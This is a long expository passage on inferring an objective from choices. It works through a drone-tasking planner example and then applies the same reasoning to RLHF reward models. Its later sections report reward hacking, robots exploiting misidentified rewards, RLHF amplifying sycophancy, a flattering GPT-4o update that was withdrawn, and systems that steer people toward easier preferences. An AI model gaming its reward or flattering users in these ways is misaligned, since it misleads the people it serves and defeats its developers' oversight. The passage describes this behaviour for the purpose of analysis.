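People sometimes behave like the second group. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of it. But long practice does not reliably produce habits. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried to create habits in people through extra training and failed each time.

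By this standard, a planner's regular choice is a habit if the planner keeps making it after learning that its result no longer has value. Regularity alone doesn't show that a choice is a habit, since a planner with a constant purpose in constant conditions will also make the same choice every time. Records of past plans rarely include cases that would distinguish habit from purpose, because nobody arranged for the results to lose their value.

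### Why choices alone cannot isolate goals

The general argument against reading goals from choices has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A planner's choice depends on the planner's goals, but also on beliefs about the situation, on which plans are possible, and on how the planner decides.
2. The file contains only the choices.
3. Many combinations of goals, beliefs, constraints and ways of deciding lead to the same choices.
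4. Choices alone therefore cannot isolate the goals.

In mission 3, the planner chose plan H, with 3 points and no losses, over plan G, with 6 points and one expected loss. The planner may value a drone at 3 points or more. But a planner who values it at 1.5 points would also choose H after learning that G's route would lose three drones instead of one, or that a drone G needs is under repair. A planner who always flies the no-loss plan on routine patrols, without comparing the figures, would choose H too.

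The second premise is too strong for most real files, which also contain maps, threat estimates and fuel limits. These narrow the possible beliefs and constraints, but they seldom show how the planner decided. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities described earlier, such as the range of 1.2 to 2 for L, the worth of a drone in coverage points. More varied missions would narrow that range only if we knew that the planner always chose the best plan.

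### A theorem about unknown ways of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let π be what a person would do in every possible situation, R an objective, and d a way of deciding, which takes an objective and returns behaviour. The pair (d, R) explains the person's behaviour if d(R) = π. The theorem is that for any π and any R, there is a d for which d(R) = π.

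The proof uses a d that ignores the objective and always returns π. No objective is therefore ruled out, and more observations cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An agent that does not know the right objective can also perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever such an agent does, its shortfall under some objective is at least half the worst possible.

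A way of deciding that ignores every goal seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that absurd explanations do very well by this measure. They give three:

- The person has no goals, and the way of deciding always returns π.
- The objective gives one point for whatever the person in fact does and nothing for anything else, and the person takes the action with the highest immediate score.
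- The objective is the negative of the one just described, and the person takes the action with the lowest immediate score.

Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, by applying d to R, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Adding a few lines to that program turns it into any of the three absurd explanations, so these are close to the shortest possible.

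Simplicity cannot even distinguish an objective from its opposite. For any decision method d, let −d be the method that reverses the sign of the objective and then applies d. Given −R, −d returns d(R), which is π again, and the program is only two minus signs longer. A planner who wants coverage, dislikes losing drones and picks the best plan behaves exactly like one who dislikes coverage, likes losing drones and always picks the worst plan for those goals.

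A realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of each human bias. Anchoring, for example, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture about length with qualitative arguments. The rest of the argument depends on a programming language in which the extra lines are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

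Inverse optimization avoids the theorem by fixing d in advance. It assumes that the planner picks the best plan or something close to it, and choosing B puts L between 1.2 and 2 only under that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational that observation alone cannot supply. They do not consider the inference hopeless. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

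### Evidence beyond the choices

Better assumptions can come from what psychologists already know about error. People tend to give too much weight to the immediate future, and many avoid risk even when it is worth taking on average. Skalse and Abate review work that builds both tendencies into inverse reinforcement learning. They also cite an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of human bias led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong one led to smaller errors. Modeling bias well matters most for mistakes that people repeat, because these mislead methods that expect mistakes to be random.

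Software can also try to learn the bias. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 by estimating how an agent decides in one step and its objective in another. Skalse and Abate report that the study found significant practical difficulties. For a tasking system, an instructor could run an exercise in which the score deducts 1.5 points for each lost drone. Suppose a planner who knows this still chooses as if a drone were worth 2.5 points, and the same planner's operational plans imply a value of 3. The true operational value is 2 if the bias adds a fixed amount to the true value, and 1.8 if it multiplies the true value by a fixed factor. Exercises with several deductions could show which, though they would not prove that the bias is the same in combat.

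A third kind of evidence concerns how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and calling his bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confident manner has convinced her that his hand is better. The same call fits both of these opposite goals, and knowing whether she had been studying her cards or Bob would help tell them apart.

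A planning system could record which figures a planner opened before choosing. If the planner never looked at expected losses, the choice is poor evidence of how much the planner values a drone. The commander's written intent and the planner's own explanation are also evidence, though a planner who says that a spare drone is "for emergencies" may only be repeating what an instructor said years ago.

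### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

Every model of a planner will be wrong in some respect. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors would leave the conclusions intact, given unlimited data. Their weaker criterion requires the learned objective to have the same best behaviour as the true one. Their stricter criterion also requires it to correctly rank all other ways of behaving. They applied both criteria to the three standard models of a demonstrator.

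| Assumed way of deciding | Harmless errors if only the best behaviour matters | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and even a correct model does not recover the ranking |
| Mostly good actions, with costly mistakes less likely | Any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | Only a wrong figure for how consistent the person is |
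| Gives up some reward to behave less predictably | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong figure for how much reward the person gives up |

Under the second model, the method will still find the best plan when a planner's mistakes are uneven, provided that in every situation the planner chooses the best option more often than any other. Habits break this condition. If a planner with no reason to hold a drone in reserve does so nine times out of ten, the most frequent choice is wrong, and the method will learn an objective under which that choice is best.

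None of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about what actions lead to or about the discount rate. The first error would occur if a planner expected to lose three drones on a route when the software's records show one. Skalse and Abate point out that these failures concern exact agreement, and that they may disappear when the objective can take only a few forms, as in a tasking system with a short list of criteria. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) used a measure of distance instead of a yes-or-no standard, and concluded that a very mild error in the assumed model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

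Peysakhovich models people who act partly on impulse, in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*. A fast, automatic system suggests an action, and a slower, deliberate one can override it at a cost. The person picks the option with the highest

deliberate value − ψ × (automatic value of the suggested option − automatic value of this option),

where ψ measures how hard it is to override the impulse. In the paper's example, a dieter's deliberate values are 1 for a kale smoothie and −1 for a donut, while the automatic values are 0 and 1. The dieter picks the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. When choosing a snack for tomorrow, the dieter discounts both values, but the automatic one more steeply. With the discount factors that the paper uses in a later simulation, 0.99 and 0.6, the limit rises to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore order the smoothie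 for tomorrow and eat the donut today. A method that assumes a single stable objective can misread this person's goals and recommend help that leaves them worse off.

The same formula fits a planner who values a drone at 1.5 points on reflection but has an automatic aversion to losses. If the planner needs another 1.5 points per drone to override the aversion, choices made just before launch will imply that L is 3, while plans made a day ahead will imply about 2.4 with the same discount factors. Comparing the two sets of plans could reveal the impulse. Treating the deliberate value as the true one is still a normative assumption, since an instinctive dislike of a route may come from experience.

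### How a habit gets into the weights

Suppose a planner with five drones always holds one back, and the software has no criterion for reserves. In one mission, a plan with all five drones covers 10 points with 2 expected losses, and a plan with four covers 8 points with 1.4. The planner chooses the second. Since this gives up 2 points to avoid 0.6 expected losses, the software infers that a drone is worth at least 3.3 points. If the planner values a drone at 1.5 points, the five-drone plan scores 7 and the four-drone plan scores 5.9.

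As with the production gaps at Dow, a weight includes the effect of something missing from the model. The error also affects decisions that have nothing to do with reserves. With L at 3.3, the solver would choose plan C in mission 1, where this planner would choose B. It also would not reliably hold a drone back, because it would send the fifth drone if that added 3 points at the same risk.

Missions without any threat would reveal the problem. If both plans have zero expected losses, no value of L explains why the planner gives up 2 points of coverage. A new criterion for drones in reserve, with a weight of at least 2 points, would fit these choices. It would fit equally well whether the planner was keeping the drone for surprises, obeying a standing order or following a routine from when batteries often failed. The weight clearly belongs in the objective only if the planner was keeping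 the drone for surprises.

Habitual choices can also outweigh considered ones when there are more of them. Suppose the planner chose H in mission 3 out of a routine of flying the no-loss plan on patrols, and the file contains three such patrols along with the choices of B and E. The table shows how far these plans fall short of the best ones at different values of L.

| L | Shortfall of B | Shortfall of E | Shortfall of the three H choices | Total |
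|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

The best-fitting value was 1.5 with one patrol on file and is 2 with three. The solver now picks F in mission 2, where the planner chose E, and in mission 1 it may return C, which ties with B. It still ranks G above H on patrols, so the habit has distorted the weights and the solver doesn't reproduce it. Habits are most likely to form on routine missions, which also tend to be the most numerous, so a method that counts every plan equally may learn least from the missions that planners thought about hardest.

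### Limits and information that the file leaves out

Nan Li, Sungwook Yoon, Subbarao Kambhampati and a colleague studied another source of error in *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (2009), which is that people cannot always choose the plan they prefer. Their example is a traveller who prefers to fly but usually drives, perhaps because they are a graduate student who cannot afford the ticket. Software that only counts trips will infer that the traveller likes driving. Their method rescales the observed plans to estimate how often the person would choose each one if it were available.

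In mission 1, suppose repairs have left the team with too few drones for plans A and B. A planner who values a drone at 1.5 points scores C at 4 and D at 3.8, and chooses C. If the software considers only C and D, it correctly infers that L is at least 1.25. If it treats all four plans as possible, it infers that L is at least 2, which excludes the true value. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with such mistakes, and Skalse and Abate describe their effects as catastrophic in some cases. A tasking system can prevent them fairly easily by saving the list of serviceable vehicles with every plan.

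Missing information is harder to handle because it may go unnoticed. In the blood-pressure example from Benac and colleagues, one cannot tell from the data whether the doctors sometimes err or the file lacks information. Benac and colleagues say that which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and their method relies on trusting the doctors.

That choice is a problem when the expert has habits. If a planner always holds back a drone for no reason, the method would search for hidden circumstances that justify it. It could always find some, because a hidden factor that encoded the planner's whole list of actions would make every one of them optimal, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. The method selects the smallest factor that is sufficient, but even a small factor could be a habit rather than a real circumstance.

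### Software that learns from its own proposals

Planners who mostly accept what the solver proposes create another problem. Suppose a planner values a drone at 1.5 points but replaces a proposed plan only for a gain of more than one point. One tasking system starts with L at 1.1 and proposes plan A in mission 1. Plan B would be 0.75 points better by the planner's values, but that gain is too small for the planner to replace A. Another system starts with L at 2.2 and proposes plan C. B is again 0.75 points better, and the planner accepts C.

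If both systems treat accepted plans as the planner's own choices, the first infers that L is at most 1.2 and the second that it is at least 2. The planner's actual value lies outside both ranges. A hundred more missions of the same kind would not correct either system, because each bases its next proposals on weights that its earlier proposals appeared to confirm.

The proposals may also change the planner. After two years of accepting C, an officer who plans a mission unaided may well choose C from habit, in which case even the demonstrations reflect the designers' estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a commercial version, in which software shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. They also show that a system rewarded for satisfying people's inferred preferences can earn more reward by pushing those people towards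 preferences that are easier to satisfy. A less sophisticated tasking system can also go wrong. If its designers judge it by the share of proposals that planners accept, its rating will rise when planners stop checking.

Two precautions would break the loop. The file should show who first produced each plan, and for some missions planners should write their own plan before they see the solver's. The second works only if it starts early, while planners still have their own ways of planning.

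### The case for learning habits

Habits can also reflect knowledge that nobody has written down. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of failing at launch, a team that sends four will have at least one failure in about 34 per cent of missions. A planner who holds one back may have learned to do so from colleagues who had seen many failed launches, and may be unable to explain why. Software that removed the reserve because it served no listed criterion would leave the team without a needed replacement in about a third of missions.

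The U.S. Army has had some success copying how its people work. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Demonstration Technology for Military Planning and Decision Making*, describe a tool that lets users of a shared planning system automate a procedure by demonstrating it. The tool went into operational use in the summer of 2010 and reduced users' workloads. It also made products and processes more standard, a benefit the developers had not expected. However, the tool learned procedures rather than priorities, and standardization would spread bad habits as efficiently as good ones.

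The strongest evidence for copying people comes from business and psychology. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Edward Bowman (1963) proposed taking the form of a decision rule from theory and estimating its coefficients from managers' own past decisions. He argued that experienced managers respond to the right things and are about right on average, but overreact one month and underreact the next. In most of the company cases he examined, following the managers' average rule would have cost less than their actual decisions did.

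In the invented mission, suppose a drone is really worth 1.6 points, but the planner acts as if it were worth 1, 1.6 or 2.2 points, each on a third of days. The planner then chooses A, B and C respectively, which score about 4.1 on average at the true value. A solver that always used the planner's average of 1.6 would always choose B and score 4.6.

Robyn Dawes collected similar results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. A weighted sum fitted to the committee's judgements did better, at 0.25. The model was useful because it applied the committee's policy in the same way to every applicant.

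But Dawes also tried weights that were not based on the committee's decisions. Random weights with the right signs reached 0.39 on average, and equal weights reached 0.48. A model can therefore outperform the person it imitates without having learned good weights. Such a model does well because somebody chose sensible criteria and it applies them consistently.

Tasking systems cannot count on equal or random weights to work so well. Applicants with good grades often have good test scores too, so many different weights produce similar rankings. A solver's best plans differ because more coverage means more losses, so changing the weights can change which plan it picks. In mission 1, the solver picks A when L is 1 and C when L is 3, although both values have the right sign. Averaging also does not remove an error that is always in the same direction. If a habit added 1 point to the worth of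 a drone every day, the average in the example would be 2.6 and the solver would always choose C. Bowman's argument supports learning from inconsistent planners much more than it supports learning from consistently wrong ones.

### Missions that separate habit from purpose

Exercises can include missions in which following a suspected habit would lead to a different plan than pursuing the planner's purpose. As in the devaluation test, the staff keeps the situation familiar but removes whatever made the usual choice worthwhile, and makes sure the planner knows it is gone.

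| Suspected habit | Test mission | Choice if it serves a purpose | Choice if it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one drone back | The mission lasts 20 minutes, and a reserve would need 30 to arrive | Send all the drones | Hold one back |
| Flying the no-loss plan on patrols | The drones are due for scrapping that evening, and losing one would do no harm | G | H |
| Flying around a village | The village is empty, and the rules allow overflights | Fly over it | Fly around it |

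Each test needs a matching mission in which the usual choice keeps its value. If the planner holds back a reserve only in the mission where it could arrive in five minutes, the practice serves a purpose. If the planner holds one back in both missions, it looks like a habit. The staff should not reveal the results between missions, because a planner who sees that the reserve was useless may learn from that. Adams and Dickinson's rats got no food during the test for the same reason.

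A few missions would be enough if slips were independent. A purposeful planner who slips in 10 per cent of missions would make the habitual choice three times in a row only once in a thousand. But the same misunderstanding could affect all three missions, or the planner might not believe that the village was empty, so the staff should ask about the choices afterwards, when the discussion can no longer influence those choices. The popcorn study suggests that people may drop a habit in unfamiliar surroundings, so the test missions should appear among ordinary ones, on the usual screens and under the usual time pressure.

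A planner can pass these tests and still pursue a purpose that is not the commander's. To check for this, the staff can present the same mission under two different intents. In one version of mission 1, the commander wants to find a missing patrol before dark and has plenty of replacement aircraft. In the other, the commander has to watch the border for a month with the drones already there. A planner who follows the intent should move towards A in the first version and towards C in the second. Choosing B in both might be reasonable, but it gives the staff reason to ask whether the planner considered the intent. A goal may also be unacceptable even if the commander shares it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists this as a limit of inverse reinforcement learning: the inferred intent may not be ethically acceptable.

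If holding a drone back is a habit, the designers can leave the affected choices out of the data. Alternatively, they can include a term for the habit when they estimate the weights, then remove it before the solver plans. If holding a drone back serves a purpose, the designers need to add a criterion for reserves to the objective. The staff can measure its weight in further missions by increasing the coverage lost by keeping the reserve until the planner sends the last drone. A planner who gives up 2 points of coverage to keep a reserve, but not 3, values it at between 2 and 3 points.

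## The same inference in training AI models on human preferences

Developers of AI chatbots also have to infer an objective from people's choices. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

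*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as inverse reinforcement learning. When a language model writes, each step adds a piece of text to what is already there, so the reward is the only unknown part of the problem. Similarly, when a tasking system's constraints are all written down, only its objective is unknown.

The usual formula for fitting a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, then

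probability of preferring x to y = exp(r(x)) ÷ (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

This is the noisy-choice formula for a planner with two options and β = 1. In mission 1, with a drone worth 1.5 points, plan B scores 4.75 and plan A scores 4, so the formula gives a 68 per cent chance of preferring B. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. Economists call this formula the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

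### One formula for several kinds of evidence

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that comparisons, corrections and demonstrations all fit this formula. Each is a noisy choice from a set of options, and the software needs only the options and the behaviour each one stands for. The table applies this to mission 1, assuming the planner never makes a mistake. L is again a drone's worth in coverage points.

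| Evidence | Options | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the planner sees A and B and picks B | A, B | L is at least 1.2 |
| Improvement: the planner replaces a proposed A with B | A, B | L is at least 1.2 |
| Correction: the planner changes one assignment in A, and the software adjusts the rest to give B | A and every plan that one change could produce, here B and D | L is between 1.2 and 2.86 |
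| Demonstration: the planner makes B unaided | A, B, C, D | L is between 1.2 and 2 |
| Halt: the planner stops A halfway | Stopping, continuing | Stopping scores at least as well as finishing A |

These are the inequalities of exact inverse optimization, which the noisy-choice formula approaches as β grows. With a finite β, each piece of evidence makes some weights more probable than others, and the software can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. It can still infer the wrong weights if its list of options is wrong, as happened when drones were under repair.

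The kind of feedback a person gives is also evidence. A planner who halts a mission instead of editing the plan probably thinks a small change would not be enough. Jeon and colleagues also ran simulations in which the software chose what kind of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. A tasking system could likewise start by learning from whole plans and then ask planners to compare pairs.

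### Where the two problems differ

A tasking objective may have five or ten weights, each for a named criterion. One of the reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) has about two billion learned parameters, and no single parameter is the weight on accuracy or politeness. Developers can see the score the model gives an answer, but they can't read how it traded such criteria against each other.

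A comparison of two answers narrows down the possible reward functions less than a whole plan does, so chatbot developers collect very large numbers of comparisons, more than a military unit could.

Those comparisons usually come from many people, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts their disagreements into score differences. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer, its score is 0.85 higher than the other's; if 95 per cent do, the gap is 2.94. The difference so calculated mixes how many people prefer an answer with how strongly they prefer it. A single planner who always chose B over A would make the difference grow without limit, unless the designers fixed the scale of the weights.

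According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a reward fitted to many raters' preferences can act as a hidden rule for combining people's interests, and it can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In a staff that shares one set of weights, an officer who wants more caution could pick the no-loss plan every time to shift the weights toward caution. A commander can settle such a disagreement by deciding how much a drone is worth, but a chatbot's raters have no commander to settle theirs.

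### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict choices well and still be a bad objective, as with the Arctic voyages. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks. They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, and fitted a small neural network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

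| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the less successful robot the higher score. The training had therefore worked as intended, and the problem was the reward.

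In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it closer to the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by carrying the food past the person's head. A weighted sum can fail in the same way. Suppose one criterion is the number of minutes after the planned arrival time, and the drones arrive a little late in every recorded plan. The weights will correctly favour arriving sooner, but the solver may then have the drones arrive an hour early, before the troops they are meant to protect.

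Tien and colleagues also varied what the reward network could observe. In the data for the reaching task, fast joint movements happened to correlate with slightly better results, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing such irrelevant inputs drastically improved its performance. Leaving out a relevant input greatly reduced performance. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward network could observe the food and 4 per cent when it couldn't. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing input mattered for learning the goal, not for carrying it out.

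These results have conflicting implications for learning planners' weights. A short list of criteria keeps out accidental patterns but is more likely to omit something important. The scratching task suggests what kind of criteria to include. The network had all the raw measurements it needed, but it didn't learn what counted as a scratch until the researchers added an input that indicated this directly. Similarly, a criterion such as "no convoy can cross unseen" may be more useful than several raw measures of coverage.

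Mistakes in the preferences made the robots behave much worse, but prediction accuracy stayed high. Some networks that predicted 99.5 per cent of preferences correctly led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 per cent. The preferences were all synthetic, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it would with human planners.

Research on much larger systems has since confirmed that a reward model can predict preferences well and still work poorly in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they give a score. These models beat simpler ones on held-out comparisons, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use them for training. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on rewards computed from images. It examines a failure that is harder to notice,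 in which the robots' success rate rises while one specific kind of error becomes more common.

In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, however, a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict how much training would improve a language model, while the spread of its scores did. The spread of scores hardly matters for tasking systems, because an exact solver finds the best plan even if it scores only a hundredth of a point higher than the next.

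### Why hard optimization leaves the data behind

A solver picks the plan with the highest estimated score, which can be high either because the plan is good or because the estimate is wrong. The more plans the solver can search, the more likely it is to find one whose estimate is far too high. Such plans tend to be unlike any in the data, because training on similar plans would have corrected the error.

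Suppose a planner dislikes each additional loss more than the last, and scores plans by coverage minus half the square of expected losses. This planner chooses B in mission 1 and E in mission 2. The software assumes a fixed value per drone. Any L from 1.2 to 1.5 fits both choices perfectly, and the software picks 1.4. The unit then gets a larger fleet, and the solver compares plan E with a new plan that covers 20 points and loses 10 drones.

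| | Coverage | Expected losses | Score at L = 1.4 | Planner's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E | 8 | 2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| New plan | 20 | 10 | 6 | −30 |

The solver picks the new plan. The planner would never have made it, so nothing on file warned against it.

The best-known measurements in language models are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better one that stands in for people's real preferences. The gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of the optimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

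Optimization can also amplify a real bias in people's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied chatbots' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that if raters favour agreement over correction strongly enough, the reward fitted to their choices will score agreement higher, and even mild optimization will then make agreement more common. To measure how often rewards have this bias, they wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

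The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the others. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A solver could likewise follow a planner's habit more consistently than the planner did.

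*PIRA* (2025) reviews the usual remedies. One is to penalize behaviour that strays far from the data, though this can also limit improvement. When Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty, their robots did even worse. Another is to fit several reward models and trust a score only where they agree. That would not help in the example, because every L from 1.2 to 1.5 rates the ten-loss plan at least as high as E. All the compatible weights rest on the mistaken assumption that each loss counts the same.

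A tasking system can use a simpler safeguard. Because there are only a few criteria, the software can check whether a proposed plan lies outside the range of the plans on file and, if it does, ask the planner before using it. No plan this planner chose had more than 2 expected losses, so the software would flag a plan with 10. It would also flag some good new plans, but the planner could approve those.

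### Errors in the model of the planner

Reward models, like planners' weights, depend on an imperfect model of how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in that model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the software assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, however, because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data.

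Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

The divergence measures how far the real probabilities of each action are from the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply those probabilities respond to the weights. As the model of the person improves, the limit on the error falls in proportion. The main condition is roughly that once raising a weight makes an option less popular, raising it further never makes that option more popular again.

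The noisy-choice model of a weighted sum meets this condition if the weights are bounded and the available plans vary in every combination of criteria. But the real planner's choices must meet it too. If a planner holds a drone back from habit, whatever the drone is worth, those choices do not respond to the weight, so c is zero and the formula gives no protection.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident, and then with ten real people steering a spacecraft in a simple landing game. They trained a program to imitate the ten players. As they changed the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, the inferred landing place became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that ordinary human errors need not be disastrous, but the software had to infer only one number, and the researchers assumed in their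 analysis that the data could identify it.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), the study of wrong bias models mentioned earlier, Lawrence Chan and colleagues also found that the wrong model did more harm than the irrationality. Software built on a model of ordinary noisy choice treated a short-sighted decision as a real preference for the nearer goal. Later work by Skalse and Abate is less reassuring than the result of Hong and colleagues, partly because it allows for many more reward functions and does not rule out the ambiguity by assumption. For a tasking system with few criteria, the result of Hong and colleagues is probably the better guide to slips and short-sightedness, but not to habits.

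### A machine that stays uncertain about the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a machine should stay uncertain about the objective instead of settling on one estimate. They described a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Since both do better when the robot knows the objective, the best strategies can include the robot asking questions and the person deliberately teaching it.

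Teaching can require the person to choose something other than their favourite option. In the paper's example, a person makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the person did that here, the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, bringing the total to 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, bringing the total to 51.

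In a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot got better results when the programs demonstrating the task tried to teach it than when they simply collected the most reward. Inverse optimization assumes that people are not teaching. Suppose a planner values a drone at 1.9 points but chooses plan C in mission 1 to signal caution, even though C scores 0.15 points less than B. Ordinary inverse optimization would wrongly conclude that a drone is worth at least 2 points.

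A commander who used such a system would therefore have to agree with its designers on how it should interpret a plan, choose exercises that reveal close trade-offs, and answer questions when the software could not determine which plan was better. Teaching the system through real operations would be harder to justify, because a slightly worse plan might lead to the loss of a drone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the best pair of strategies in their proposal assumes somebody can program both players, including the person, which is impossible. Researchers also doubted that a machine could plan over so many possible goals, or that anyone could model people well enough. Uncertainty helps only if the true goal is among the possibilities, so software with no criterion for noise will never prompt the planner to say whether flying over a village is acceptable.

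Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) answered the doubt about scale with AssistanceZero, a program that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. A standard learning method built at most 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero, which predicts the goal and the player's next actions before it plans, built 27 per cent and reduced the number of actions the simulated player took from 200 to 158.

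Real players rated the program's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks itself after a player removed one or two wrong ones. The best model of the player combined planning with imitation of recorded games, and it needed only 18 games by five people. The researchers did not compare their program with full RLHF, and they leave training chatbots with such games to future work.

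*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, as a commander's intent may. It gives efficient methods that approach at least 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But the person has to follow an algorithm too, and the faster version requires both sides to share a code from the start. The preferences also must not depend on what the assistant did earlier, so the guarantee would not cover a planner whose habits come from the solver's proposals.

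### What readable weights make easier to check

A commander can question a weight of 1.4 points per drone directly. At that value, 15 more points of coverage justify losing ten more drones, and a commander who hears this will probably object before any mission. The objection would reveal the mistaken assumption behind the ten-loss plan, which went undetected despite a perfect record of predictions. Designers can also check the list of criteria for irrelevant ones and change one weight without retraining anything. Shapira and colleagues propose to reduce flattery by penalizing agreement with false beliefs, but this requires a program that reliably recognizes agreement, which is difficult when a reply only implies it.

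Readable weights don't show which objectives are missing from the list, or how much of the weight on losses comes from delay or a habit of keeping drones in reserve. Skalse and Abate note that inferred preferences don't have to be the true ones if the aim is only to imitate someone, but they do if the aim is to understand that person's motives. A commander who reads the weights as the staff's priorities is trying to understand motives, so it isn't enough for the weights to predict the staff's choices.

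A short list also doesn't settle who should control the objective. Jeon and colleagues point out that software that adapts to its users takes control away from its designers, who may need to fix some limits in advance when safety is at stake. In a tasking system, a commander could cap expected losses with a constraint that learning from planners would not change.
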